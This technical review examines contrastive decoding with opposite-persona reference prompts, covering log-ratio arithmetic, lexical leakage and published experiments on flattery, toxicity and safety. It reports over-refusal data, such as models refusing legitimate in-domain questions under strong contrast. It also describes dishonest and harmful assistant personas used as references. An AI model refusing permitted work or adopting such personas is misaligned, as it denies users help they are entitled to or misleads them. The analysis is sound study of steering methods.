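The bracket containing s is the log-ratio against the default assistant. The other bracket is positive for every token to which the default assistant gives a higher probability than the opposite persona does. Subtracting a flatterer is therefore the same as subtracting the assistant and adding a push of equal strength α from the flatterer towards the assistant. This extra push works against flattery, but it also promotes the assistant's other habits. If the flatterer writes short, gushing replies and the assistant writes long, balanced ones, the critic's replies become longer and more balanced, even if the critic prompt specifies the reverse.

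### How each prompt moves the scores

Bi and colleagues measured how a positive and a negative prompt each affect a model's choice between supplied text and its own memory. They paired questions from MQuAKE with false statements, so that the text supported one answer and the model's memory another. For each question, they recorded the scores of both answers at the first token where the answers differ. The positive prompt, which told the model to answer from the text, clearly raised the scores of the supplied answers and left those of the remembered answers stable or slightly lower. The negative prompt, which told the model to answer from memory, raised the scores of the remembered answers but hardly changed those of the supplied ones.

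The two prompts thus act on different tokens, and the subtraction combines their effects. One question asks for the official language of Roberto Merhi's country, which is Spain, and the supplied text claims that Spain's official language is Arabic. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the positive prompt raised the logit of "Arabic" from 17.435 to 18.141 and left "Spanish" almost unchanged at 19.435, still 1.294 ahead. If the reference is the model without that prompt, the log-ratio favours "Arabic" by 0.709, and α must exceed 1.83 to change the answer. If a negative prompt raised "Spanish" by one logit in the reference, the log-ratio would favour "Arabic" by 1.709, and an α of 0.76 would be enough. The best argument for an opposite reference is that it adds to the contrast even where the target prompt has little effect of its own.

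Finished answers show a similar pattern. The table gives results on Natural Questions with contradicting passages. Each cell lists the percentage of supplied answers, which should be high, then the percentage of remembered answers, which should be low. The "opinion" prompt, a known technique, words the question so that the model treats the passage as someone's view and reports it.

| Model | No steering prompt | Opinion prompt alone | Positive prompt contrasted with negative |
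|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.4 / 43.8 | 74.6 / 15.4 | 76.0 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.9 / 34.1 | 70.0 / 21.0 | 72.7 / 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 46.2 / 58.6 | 73.4 / 17.0 | 86.2 / 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4 / 32.4 | 82.6 / 21.8 | 90.4 / 14.4 |

With the two Llama models, the contrast produced only one to three points more supplied answers than the opinion prompt, but it cut remembered answers by more than half. This is consistent with the negative prompt acting mainly on remembered answers. Bi and colleagues report an average improvement of 62.64% in supplied answers on this dataset over the model with no steering prompt, but for Llama-2-7B, the opinion prompt alone achieves nearly all of that improvement. They didn't contrast the same positive prompt with a neutral one, so the negative prompt's own contribution is unknown.

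### When the opposite of a fault is another fault

An opposite persona works well as the reference when there are only two possible answers, because moving away from one means moving towards the other. But a character trait can have more than one opposite. The opposite of flattery may be honesty or cruelty, so a log-ratio against a flattering reference rewards both.

Suppose an honest reviewer describes a decent essay as "excellent" with probability 0.25, "decent" with 0.60 and "terrible" with 0.15. A default assistant might give these words 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and a flatterer 0.90, 0.095 and 0.005. At α = 1, subtracting the assistant keeps "decent" the most likely word at 0.58, with "terrible" at 0.33. Subtracting the flatterer makes "terrible" the most likely at 0.54, with "decent" at 0.45. The flatterer almost never writes "terrible", so that word has the largest log-ratio, even though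 the honest reviewer gives it the lowest probability of the three. A smaller α would help, since "terrible" becomes the most likely word only above about 0.89, but a plausibility filter at 0.1 would not remove it.

A persona in the middle of a range has no single opposite. For example, a twelve-year-old's prose lies between a toddler's and a professor's. Subtracting the professor makes the prose simpler and subtracting the toddler makes it more elaborate, but neither keeps it at a twelve-year-old's level. Strong contrast with the default assistant already made the eighteen-year-old persona's essays too simple. Using a professor as the reference might well make them even simpler, though nobody seems to have tried it.

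### Refusing questions outside the assistant's field

Dong and colleagues compared a default assistant with an opposite persona on OffTopicEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt assigns the model a field, such as medicine, and the model should answer questions within that field and refuse all others. For each of 21 fields, they drew 50 questions inside the field and 50 outside it. The benchmark also contains disguised questions, which are off-topic questions worded to trick the model into answering. The opposite persona prompt described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role.

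Each cell below gives three percentages: in-domain questions accepted, off-topic questions refused and disguised questions refused. All three should be high.

| Model | Prompt alone | Default, α = 1 | Default, α = 2 | Opposite, α = 2 | Opposite, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 / 17.9 / 1.4 | 72.5 / 60.6 / 15.4 | 43.9 / 80.7 / 30.4 | 97.1 / 55.3 / 3.5 | 96.2 / 62.8 / 4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 65.5 / 35.1 | 36.5 / 76.2 / 43.8 | 25.1 / 86.0 / 62.2 | 76.1 / 54.2 / 24.1 | 78.4 / 53.4 / 26.5 |
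| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 / 33.1 / 44.7 | 83.8 / 46.5 / 56.5 | 75.0 / 59.2 / 67.3 | 92.9 / 46.5 / 35.1 | 93.8 / 50.4 / 34.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 / 51.9 / 17.7 | 79.9 / 61.3 / 36.9 | 73.1 / 78.6 / 43.2 | 93.6 / 64.6 / 15.9 | 93.6 / 67.0 / 14.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3 / 50.3 / 13.5 | 66.0 / 75.5 / 22.5 | 61.0 / 77.2 / 29.9 | 93.8 / 54.0 / 12.6 | 94.4 / 54.6 / 12.7 |

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are the strongest evidence for using the opposite persona. The model refuses about the same share of off-topic questions with the default reference at α = 1 (60.6%) as with the opposite persona at α = 3 (62.8%). But it also refuses 27% of legitimate questions with the default reference, compared with only 4% with the opposite persona. The two larger Qwen models also do better with the opposite persona at α = 3 than with the default assistant at α = 1, accepting more legitimate questions and refusing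 more off-topic ones.

On disguised questions, however, the default reference leads to more refusals than the opposite reference at the same α in all five models. In four of the five, the opposite reference leads to fewer refusals than the prompt with no contrast. The exception is Llama, where the rate rises only from 1.4% to 4.8%. These results, from Dong and colleagues' own tables, contradict their claim that the benefit of an explicit opposite is particularly evident on these questions because it targets the failure directly.

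A model can refuse more questions without getting better at telling disguised questions from legitimate ones. With the default reference at α = 2, Llama accepts 43.9% of legitimate questions and 69.7% of disguised ones, so it refuses many of both kinds and refuses legitimate questions more often. With the opposite reference at the same strength, it accepts about 97% of both, so neither reference makes it selectively refuse disguised questions. Qwen-2.5-14B is better at distinguishing the two. With the prompt alone, it accepts legitimate questions 34 points more often than disguised ones. The default reference at α = 2 widens this gap to 42 points, and the opposite reference narrows it to 28.

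For ordinary off-topic questions, the opposite persona does better by the same calculation. At α = 2, the gap between the acceptance rates for legitimate and off-topic questions is 5 to 28 points wider with the opposite reference in all five models. This measure weights wrong refusals and wrong answers equally, which may not suit every operator, since a medical service, for example, might prefer wrong refusals.

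Dong and colleagues also describe the overall scores of the two references as comparable. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates, so disguised questions make up half of the refusal part. With each reference at its best tested strength, Llama scores 49.9 with the default and 50.1 with the opposite, and Qwen-2.5-7B scores 45.4 and 52.9. For the other three models, the default is ahead by 7 to 10 points. These comparisons are uneven because Dong and colleagues tested the default only up to α = 2 but the opposite up to α = 3. With the default, the scores of the two larger Qwen models were still rising at α = 2, so a test at α = 3 might have increased its lead.

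The most puzzling result is that the opposite persona was a weaker reference than the default assistant. All five models refused fewer off-topic questions with the opposite persona at both α = 1 and α = 2, and Llama needed α = 3 to refuse as many as it did with the default reference at α = 1. By the usual argument, the opposite persona should have the stronger effect, because subtracting a character that answers everything should strongly favour refusal.

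In Qwen-2.5-7B, subtracting the overly helpful persona lowered the refusal of off-topic questions from 65.5% to 53.4%, when it was meant to increase refusals. It also raised the acceptance of legitimate questions from 53.3% to 78.4%, so the model became more willing to answer both kinds. The change was partly an improvement, because the prompt alone had made the model refuse nearly half of the questions it should have answered.

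If the opposite reference leads to an answer where the default leads to a refusal, the algebra implies that the bracket containing o must have favoured the answer's token over the refusal's. One possible reason is that cheerful answers and polite refusals can begin with the same word. Suppose the restricted assistant starts with "I'm" with probability 0.55, on the way to "I'm sorry", or with "The" with probability 0.45, on the way to an answer. The overly helpful persona starts with "I'm" with probability 0.90, on the way to "I'm happy to help", and with "The" with probability 0.10. At α = 1, the contrast raises "The" to 0.86 and the model answers the question. The contrast penalises "I'm" because the overly helpful persona favours it, even though that persona would never have refused. Recording the probabilities of the first few tokens under all three prompts would show whether this happened.

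### How harmful the opposite prompt has to be

Most tests of opposite prompts come from safety research, where the behaviour to avoid is easy to describe. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) used a standard safety prompt as the target. Their reference, which they call a reverse prompt, describes an unhelpful and dishonest assistant that ignores moral limits. They subtracted half of the reference logits for written answers (α = 1 in the main formula) and 0.7 of them for multiple-choice questions (α of about 2.3).

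They also ran the reverse prompt by itself to see how much harm it did. With the safety prompt, Alpaca-13B, an early instruction-tuned model, gave harmless answers to 71.5% of the requests in the DangerousQA test. The figure fell to 18% with the reverse prompt alone and rose to 85% when the reverse prompt was subtracted. Both effects were small on CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test of responsible judgement, where accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.9% with the reverse prompt and rose to 85.3% when that prompt was subtracted. Zhong and colleagues report a strong positive correlation on CValues between the harm that a reverse prompt does alone and the gain from subtracting it, but they give no coefficient. Across the four tests for which they print both figures, with two Alpaca models, the correlation is about 0.7, but eight pairs of numbers from such closely related models can't establish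 much more than its direction.

The correlation suggests a simple check, which is to run the opposite prompt alone. If the model's behavior hardly changes, subtracting that prompt's output probably won't help much. But some of the harm measured this way comes from removing the safety prompt, not from the reverse prompt's description of a bad assistant. Alpaca-7B gave harmless answers to 69% of the DangerousQA requests with the safety prompt, 25% with no system prompt and 24% with the reverse prompt, so removing the safety prompt accounts for almost all of the drop. On CValues, accuracy was 68.8% with the safety prompt and 4.7 points lower with the reverse prompt, and removing the safety prompt accounts for 3.0 of those points.

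The choice of reference mattered correspondingly little on CValues. Alpaca-7B gained 2.6 points with an empty system prompt as the reference, 2.9 with random words, 3.3 with the safety prompt after its key words were replaced by their opposites, and 3.7 with the rewritten reverse prompt. The difference was larger on SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test. The empty reference lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in Chinese and 5.1 in English, while the rewritten reverse prompt raised it by 1.2 and 0.5. An opposite prompt resembles the safety prompt in length and subject, so subtracting its effect cancels more of what is unrelated to safety.

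The reverse prompt also combines several faults. It asks for dishonesty, rudeness, unhelpfulness and obedience to harmful requests. Subtracting it raised Alpaca-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 37.3% to 43.2%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes ordinary answers worse too, so subtracting it improves them. But because the prompt combines these faults, an experimenter can't tell which of them produced which gain. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) instead write a separate pair of opposed prompts for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and combine the contrasts so that a user can balance one objective against another.

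Bi and colleagues report much larger safety gains on more recent models. On SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests, the share of safe responses rose from 12.2% to 95.3% with Llama-3-8B, from 17.6% to 76.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 9.9% to 38.7% with Mistral-7B. They don't report results for the positive prompt alone, which may account for much of the gain. In the DangerousQA test of Alpaca-7B, harmlessness rose from 25% with no system prompt to 76.5% with the full contrast, and the safety prompt alone accounted for 44 of those 51.5 points. Bi and colleagues also omit positive-prompt results for honesty, where accuracy on TruthfulQA's single-answer questions rose by 2.2 to 17.3 points.

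### Hand-written and optimised opposites

If a more harmful opposite gives a larger gain, it makes sense to search for the most harmful one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, did this with soft prompts, sequences of vectors that the model reads in place of words and that need not correspond to any text. They started from a hand-written safe prompt and a hand-written opposite, then adjusted the vectors of each on 600 pairs of requests and responses. Training the safe prompt made refusals of harmful requests more likely and compliance less likely, and training the opposite did the reverse. They also trained both prompts to keep ordinary answers to harmless requests likely. This addresses the worry about unwanted habits, because the log-ratio stays near zero where the two prompts agree on harmless requests.

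They tested seven models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on five sets of 100 harmful requests, at a strength equivalent to α = 1, and had ChatGPT judge the responses. With the hand-written safe prompt alone, 71.4% of responses were harmless. Contrasting it with the hand-written opposite raised this to 84.4%, and contrasting it with an empty system prompt raised it to 85.4%. Both comparisons follow Instructive Decoding, an earlier method that contrasts an instruction with an altered one. The hand-written opposite was therefore no better as a reference than an empty prompt, which had the higher average in four of the seven models. The optimised pair reached 92.4%.

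For two models without safety training, Zhao and colleagues also mixed optimised, hand-written and empty prompts. These are the average percentages of harmless responses over three of the test sets.

| Target prompt | Reference prompt | Llama-2-uncensored-7B | Llama-3-uncensored-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written safe | Empty | 87.7 | 91.0 |
| Hand-written safe | Hand-written opposite | 82.3 | 86.0 |
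| Hand-written safe | Optimised opposite | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| Optimised safe | Empty | 79.3 | 97.3 |
| Optimised safe | Hand-written opposite | 88.0 | 97.7 |
| Optimised safe | Optimised opposite | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| Empty | Optimised opposite | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Making the opposite more harmful helped slightly when the target was the hand-written safe prompt, as the correlation in the ROSE experiments would predict. But the empty reference, which contains no harmful instructions, did at least as well. The opposites were clearly better than the empty reference only for Llama-2 with the optimised safe prompt. Each figure is based on 300 requests, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The gap between 79.3% and 94.7% is too large to be chance, and suggests that how much an opposite helps depends on the target prompt.

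When the target prompt was empty, only 17% of responses were harmless even with the most harmful reference, so subtracting a bad persona isn't enough to create a good one. These models had learned to follow instructions from data without safety examples, so they likely assign refusals very little probability unless prompted to refuse. The contrast multiplies that probability, but at α = 1 the result is still too small to change the answer.

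### Wrong examples and weaker models

A negative prompt can also fail because the model performs too well under it. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on school mathematics problems with that year's LLaMA models, which had no chat training. Their negative prompt contained worked examples with wrong solutions collected from the 7B model, rather than a description of a bad student. They used α = 0.5 and compared this reference with a separate 1.5B model prompted with correct examples.

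| Target model | Ordinary decoding | Same model with wrong examples as reference | 1.5B model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.4 | 17.5 | 22.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.3 | 36.9 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0 | 52.0 | 56.8 |

Using the negative prompt as the reference raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while using the small model raised it by 3.6 to 7.8 points. Giving the small model the wrong examples as well made it a worse reference, and the 65B model's score fell from 56.8% to 54.7%. On their own, the wrong examples did limited damage, lowering the 65B model's score from 51.2% to 41.3%, whereas examples with no reasoning lowered it to 13.5%. Even a faulty solution shows how to work through a problem in steps. O'Brien and Lewis suggest a prompt that impairs the model more might work better.

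Their other results show that poor performance alone does not make a model a good reference. The fully trained 7B model solves about 11% of the problems, far fewer than the 65B model does with wrong examples, yet subtracting it lowered the 65B model's score to 49.9%. Subtracting a copy of the 7B model from a tenth of the way through its training raised the score to 57.0%. One explanation is that the fully trained model rarely reaches the right answer but still gives high probability to many of the correct steps, so the subtraction penalises those steps too. An opposite persona can cause the same problem. An overly helpful doctor and a properly restricted one give much the same medical advice, and the contrast lowers the score of any correct wording that the overly helpful one favours more strongly.

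## Suppressing a trait's words instead of the behaviour

A reference prompt can name the unwanted trait or describe the behaviour. To steer a model away from flattery, an experimenter might use the reference prompt "You are given to flattery" or "You praise every piece of work, however weak". These mean nearly the same thing to a person, but they can change the model's predictions in different places, and that difference causes lexical leakage.

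### How a named trait leaks

Language models tend to repeat words already in their context, so a prompt containing "flattery" makes that word and its relatives more likely in the answer. If only the reference prompt contains "flattery", the word's log-ratio is strongly negative, and the subtraction suppresses it more than almost any other word. But "This is a brilliant essay" flatters without using the word. If the model is about as likely to write that sentence under either prompt, its log-ratio is near zero and the contrast hardly affects it, so the answers still flatter the user even though they no longer mention flattery.

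Suppose a user submits a weak essay, and the reply can begin with "Brilliant", "Flattery" (as in "Flattery won't help you") or "Unfortunately". Under the target prompt, the model gives these words probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The table shows the effect of two references at α = 1. The numbers are again invented.

| Reference prompt | Reference probabilities (Brilliant / Flattery / Unfortunately) | Log-ratios | Result at α = 1 |
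|---|---|---|---|
| Names flattery | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0 / −1.39 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.01 / 0.57 |
| Describes the conduct | 0.85 / 0.05 / 0.10 | −0.53 / 0 / 1.50 | 0.12 / 0.02 / 0.85 |

Subtracting the prompt that names flattery cuts the probability of the word "Flattery" by about four-fifths, but the probability of the flattering reply only falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Subtracting the prompt that describes flattery lowers it to 0.12. The naming prompt would need an α of about 5 to lower "Brilliant" relative to "Unfortunately" as much as the description does.

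Even the small fall to 0.42 depends on where the naming prompt takes the extra probability for "Flattery" from. In the table it all comes from "Unfortunately", so the prompt also makes the model slightly more flattering. If it came from the other two words in proportion to their probabilities, the reference probabilities would be 0.42, 0.20 and 0.38, and the contrast would give 0.52, 0.01 and 0.47. The flattering reply would then be more likely than with no contrast. This is pure lexical leakage, and it works like a word ban in that one word nearly disappears and the others share its probability without changing their odds against one another.

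A plausibility filter can make such a reference useless. With the threshold at 0.1, "Flattery" only just passes, because it is exactly a tenth as probable as "Brilliant". If it were any less probable, the filter would remove it whatever the reference, and a reference that only promoted that word would have no effect.

Real prompts probably affect both the trait's words and the behaviour. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) had the open model Qwen3-4B continue lists of numbers, and compared its internal state under system prompts such as "You love ravens" with its state under "You are a helpful assistant". Part of the difference specific to each trait pointed towards the embedding of the trait word (the vector that represents the word in the model), with a cosine similarity of 0.32, against 0.006 for the words of other traits. Another part carried meaning, such as an animal's size and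 speed, and appeared in earlier layers. Naming a trait therefore also brings in some of its meaning, but measurements on lists of numbers don't show how much of the effect on a conversation would be vocabulary.

### When the target prompt names the trait

The same tendency to repeat words causes the opposite problem when the trait's name is in the target prompt. The contrast then promotes the trait word, and the model talks about the trait. Suppose the target prompt says "You value honesty above everything" and the reference is a default assistant. The reply to the weak essay can begin with "Honestly" (probability 0.30 under the target and 0.03 under the reference), "Lovely" (0.50 and 0.82) or "Weak" (0.20 and 0.15). At α = 1, "Honestly" rises to 0.84 because it has the largest log-ratio. "Weak", the honest answer, falls to 0.07, even though the honesty prompt had made it more likely than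 the default assistant did. The decoder then appends "Honestly" to both contexts, and the sentence can still continue "this is lovely".

He et al. got a similar result when they described the user as a toddler. The strongest contrast made the model call the user a toddler. An explanation for a small child needs short words and familiar examples, but it doesn't need to mention toddlers.

A prompt that forbids a trait by name has the same problem, because it still mentions the trait. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, discuss the prompt "The following text is not racist". A person who reads this expects a text related to racism, since otherwise nobody would have added the remark, and a sentence about the weather becomes an unlikely continuation. Schick and colleagues expect a language model to react the same way, which is one of their reasons for subtracting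 a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour instead of adding one that forbids it. Kim and Choi's measurements support this. Telling a model to love something, to think about it often or to hate it changed its average internal state in similar ways, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.89.

One possible remedy is to use the trait word in both prompts, so that its effect largely cancels, as with any shared wording. If the target prompt is "You never resort to flattery" and the reference prompt is "You constantly resort to flattery", the contrast can act on the difference between "never" and "constantly".

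### Keywords, descriptions and a list of banned words

Schick and colleagues ran an early test of short names against longer descriptions. They used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Their method, self-debiasing, computes the probability of each next word w twice. The first time the model sees only the text x that it has to continue. The second time the same text follows a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:", which makes threats more likely. The difference is

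Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | the sentence, then x)

and the new probability of a word is proportional to

p(w | x) if Δ(w) ≥ 0

p(w | x) × exp(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

The constant λ sets the strength, and in practice the factor exp(λΔ) never goes below 0.01. To avoid several attributes at once, the method computes a difference for each and uses the lowest.

The scaling penalises words that the added sentence makes more likely but does not boost words that it makes less likely, so the odds between any two unpenalised words stay the same. In the flattery example with λ = 100, subtracting the naming prompt under this rule gives "Brilliant" 0.53 and "Unfortunately" 0.47, while "Flattery" falls to almost zero. The flattering reply gains slightly because "Unfortunately" is not boosted for being less likely under the reference. With the description as the reference, "Brilliant" falls to 0.01.

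Like the rule of Yona and colleagues, self-debiasing uses differences between probabilities instead of ratios, so it penalizes rare words lightly and common words heavily. If the added sentence raises a rare word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, self-debiasing at λ = 100 multiplies that probability by 0.41, while the main formula at α = 1 multiplies it by 0.1. For a common word that rises from 0.50 to 0.60, self-debiasing multiplies by 0.01 and the main formula by 0.83. Trait words are rare in most answers, so lexical leakage may well be worse with log-ratios than in these experiments.

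Schick and colleagues tested the method on 1,225 opening passages that tend to make language models produce toxic text. GPT-2 XL continued each one for 20 tokens, and Perspective API, an automatic service for rating comments, scored the continuations for six attributes. The full descriptions included "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" for toxicity and "a threat" for threats. The keyword version put single labels in brackets before the text, including "rude", "racist", "violent" and "threat". For comparison, they stopped the model from generating any of 403 banned words.

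The table gives the percentage of continuations with each attribute. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower values are better.

| Method | Average of six attributes | Profanity | Sexually explicit | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 39.4 | 53.5 | 36.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Descriptions, λ = 50 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 19.2 |
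| Descriptions, λ = 100 | 17.6 | 24.6 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 21.4 |
| Keywords, λ = 100 | 22.3 | 30.8 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 19.5 |
| Ban on 403 words | 27.2 | 34.8 | 22.8 | 15.4 | not given |

At λ = 100, the descriptions reduced undesired text to 17.6% and the keywords reduced it to 22.3%. Schick and colleagues conclude that the model can make good use of descriptions that go beyond simple keywords. But at that strength the descriptions also worsened ordinary prediction more than the keywords did. Schick and colleagues therefore compare the keywords with the descriptions at λ = 50, where the perplexities are nearly equal, and the gap in undesired text shrinks to 1.5 percentage points.

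The experiment also doesn't show whether describing conduct works better than naming it, though its results slightly favour fuller wording. The keywords and descriptions appear in different templates, and profanity has a description but no keyword. Several descriptions also name the trait. For sexually explicit text, the description and the keyword are almost the same words, and the two versions tie at 20.4% when perplexity is about equal. Even the longer descriptions mostly add more labels, such as "disrespectful" and "hateful". None of them describes conduct the way "announces a plan to hurt the reader" describes a threat.

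The word ban removed about a third of the profanity but hardly any of the threats, which fell only from 16.2% to 15.4%. This makes sense, because a sentence like "I'm going to hunt you down" contains no word that belongs on such a list. Subtracting the keyword prompts, which contained only trait names, cut threats to 8.9%. That counts against the strongest version of the lexical-leakage worry, in which subtracting a name does no more than ban words. However, the label "threat" may not account for the whole drop, since the method applied all eight keywords together and "violent" or "aggressive" may have helped.

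Toxicity is an easy case for methods that suppress words. Profanity consists of particular words, and hateful remarks often contain them, so removing those words removes much of the behaviour. Schick and colleagues warn that Perspective API may rely too much on individual words. A method that only replaced offensive terms could therefore score well even if the text remained hostile.

As a check on the software's scores, three people judged each continuation of 100 of the passages, with the descriptions at λ = 100. They found undesired attributes much less often than the software did, but the rate fell by a similar proportion, from 25.2% to 12.7% on average, so the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the scoring software. The raters didn't see outputs from the keywords or the word ban, so we can't tell from their judgements whether those methods removed hostility or only hostile words.

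In one printed example, the opening passage quotes a man who has just sworn at someone and begun a new clause with "I". GPT-2 XL completed it with a death threat repeated three times, and wrote exactly the same words with self-debiasing at λ = 10. The passage probably made the threat so likely that the added sentence could hardly raise its probability, which would leave Δ near zero. The log-ratio has the same limit. If a model is already almost certain to flatter under the target prompt, a flattering reference can't make it much more certain, so the flattering words keep nearly all their probability.

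### Insults and political bias

In *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) applied self-debiasing to insults and political bias, which depend less on particular words. They used GPT-2 XL with λ = 50 and repeated the tests of the six original attributes, whose average scores fell by 41% to 63%. The insult score fell by only 27%, from 0.29 to 0.21, and the political-bias score by 21%, from 0.26 to 0.21.

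The model recognised insults better than any other attribute, so poor recognition doesn't explain the weaker result. When Kumar and colleagues asked it whether a finished text contained an insult, it agreed with the scoring service 72% of the time. Agreement was lowest for attacks on someone's identity, at 61%, yet self-debiasing cut those by 53%. The model could judge the whole sentence in that test, but the decoder has to penalise each word or leave it alone before the rest of the sentence exists. An insult built from ordinary words may become recognisable only at the end.

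Kumar and colleagues then compared word frequencies with and without self-debiasing. The method made some words much rarer, most prominently "Trump" in the political texts, but not common words such as "going". In one continuation, it replaced a claim that Trump was not a man of his word with a claim that the president had no idea what he was talking about, and the text's score for political bias rose. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the method censors explicit language and does not effectively prevent biased text.

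Their evidence for this is suggestive but limited. They define trigger words as words whose frequency fell significantly, so trigger words become less frequent by definition. They also print only three example continuations for each trait. They scored political bias with a different service and transformed the scores with a curve they fitted, so the 21% fall isn't strictly comparable with the other figures. The result for insults is more solid because Perspective API scored both insults and the original six attributes.

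The "Trump" example also differs from lexical leakage in the strict sense, because the description of political bias refers to a one-sided perspective on an issue and doesn't mention Trump. Subtracting it suppressed a word common in slanted writing but left the slant in place. A prompt can therefore affect the wrong vocabulary without naming the trait, if certain topics usually accompany that trait. An experimenter who describes a flatterer as someone who praises essays might find that the model writes less about essays.

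Another example shows how the scoring can hide such a failure. The original continuation insulted a feminist with a swear word. Self-debiasing replaced it with a remark about her sexual morals that contained no swear words. The insult score dropped sharply, but Kumar and colleagues still judged the remark offensive.

### A trait whose usual words are unavailable

Subtracting a trait's name may sometimes amount to banning words. Kim and Choi studied how such a ban affects a trait in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. A system prompt told the model to love an animal or feel an emotion, and the user asked it to continue a list of numbers or symbols. Kim and Choi excluded chosen tokens at every decoding step instead of using contrastive decoding.

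They first banned all the characters the list required, such as every digit, which made the task impossible. The model often wrote the trait's name instead. Under prompts, this happened in 104 of 192 combinations of model, trait and list format. For traits whose names appeared, they next banned the name and then every token containing its first three letters. Told to love snails, Qwen3-4B first wrote "snail" over and over. It wrote "snai" when the name was banned, and made-up words such as "snill" and "snoo" when the first three letters were banned.

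In most groups of rare animals, fragments of the name replaced 70% to 100% of the banned names. After the second ban, 67% to 91% of this excess moved to strings that shared only the name's first two letters. Words with related meanings never accounted for more than 2%. The ban therefore moved the trait to the nearest available spelling rather than to synonyms.

In all 192 prompted cases, the part of the internal state that distinguished a trait from the others stayed closer to that trait's original state than to the state of any other trait in its group. A ban changes which tokens the model can write, but it doesn't change how the model processes the prompt or, at any given point in the text, the odds between any two permitted tokens. A contrast that lowers only the probability of a trait's name has the same limitation, because the disposition remains and can influence every other word.

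The experiment can't show whether the model acts on that disposition, since a list of numbers or symbols leaves no room for flattery or rudeness. The closest evidence comes from ordinary number lists with no ban. When the model was told to love lions, its share of numbers of 700 and above was 6.6 percentage points higher than the neutral model's, while a prompt about mice or snails shifted the balance towards small numbers. Across 28 animals, the balance between large and small numbers correlated with body weight (r = 0.50) and top speed (r = 0.49). A list of animal words wouldn't catch this pattern, because the outputs contain only digits.

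Word bans worked better on traits that Kim and Choi had trained into a model than on traits that came from a system prompt. Fine-tuning models on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the raven" mostly taught them to favour the first fragment of the animal's name. Training on sentences that expressed dislike of the animal promoted the name just as much. The trained preference was little more than a tendency to produce a word, so banning the word's first fragment was enough to suppress it. Traits that came from a system prompt also carried meaning, and persona prompts install traits this way.

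### A word contrast that changed behaviour

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, report results that seem to contradict the worry about contrasts built from words. They use activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state during generation instead of subtracting one set of token scores from another. To build the vector, they ask the model to guess a word from clues. One prompt might give "money, finance, teller, account", which suggests "bank", and the other "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggests "treasury". Neither prompt contains the word it suggests. The vector is the average difference between the model's internal states at the end of the two prompts.

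Wang and colleagues applied this to behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, using one vector from sycophancy to honesty and another from compliance to refusal. They tested each on 120 prompts in which the user made a doubtful claim or a harmful request. A judge model, GPT-4o, scored the answers from 0 to 2 for the intended behaviour. They also used 100 prompts for which agreeing or complying was the right response, so a high score on these means the model disagreed or refused without good reason.

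| Behaviour and method | Score where the behaviour is wanted | Score where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, no steering | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Honesty, clue lists | 1.54 | 0.30 |
| Refusal, no steering | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Refusal, clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 |

The scores rose far more where the behaviour was wanted, so the vectors did more than make the model disagree or refuse indiscriminately. Wang and colleagues call the behavioural results preliminary because they tested only one model and two behaviours and chose the behaviour words by hand.

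However, the clues are mostly words that people use to carry out the behaviour, such as "agree", "absolutely" and "brilliant" for sycophancy, and "actually", "wrong" and "mistaken" for honesty. In one example, a user suggested that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and the steered model began its correction with "Actually". Starting this way can sustain the behaviour for the rest of the answer, because the model has to continue from a word that usually introduces a correction. A word that only names the behaviour, such as "flattery", has much less effect on what must follow.

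The clues are also not fully separate from the names. The procedure is supposed to reject any clue that repeats the word it suggests, but two of the printed lists for refusal contain "refuse".

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method, only on nouns, in which the contrast contains little except the words themselves. It builds the vector by subtracting one word's embedding from the other's. On sentences that already suited the target word, it averaged 0.43 out of 2, against 1.28 for the clue lists, and it damaged fluency much more. In one test, the sentence "The government moved public reserves to the" should have ended with a bank instead of the treasury, but the simpler version produced "bank of the river". The model used the right word with the wrong meaning, much as a persona prompt can make a model say "honestly" before it flatters.

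These results don't refute the lexical-leakage explanation, because the clues that worked were words that enact the behaviour. They suggest that a reference prompt should include examples of the behaviour, such as "You open with 'Brilliant!' and agree with whatever the user claims". Because the model tends to repeat its context, the flattering words would then become more likely under the reference, and the subtraction would lower their scores. The contrast might still suppress only the examples in the prompt, so that the model writes "Superb" instead of "Brilliant". Wang and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because adding a vector to the internal state may generalise differently from subtracting token scores.

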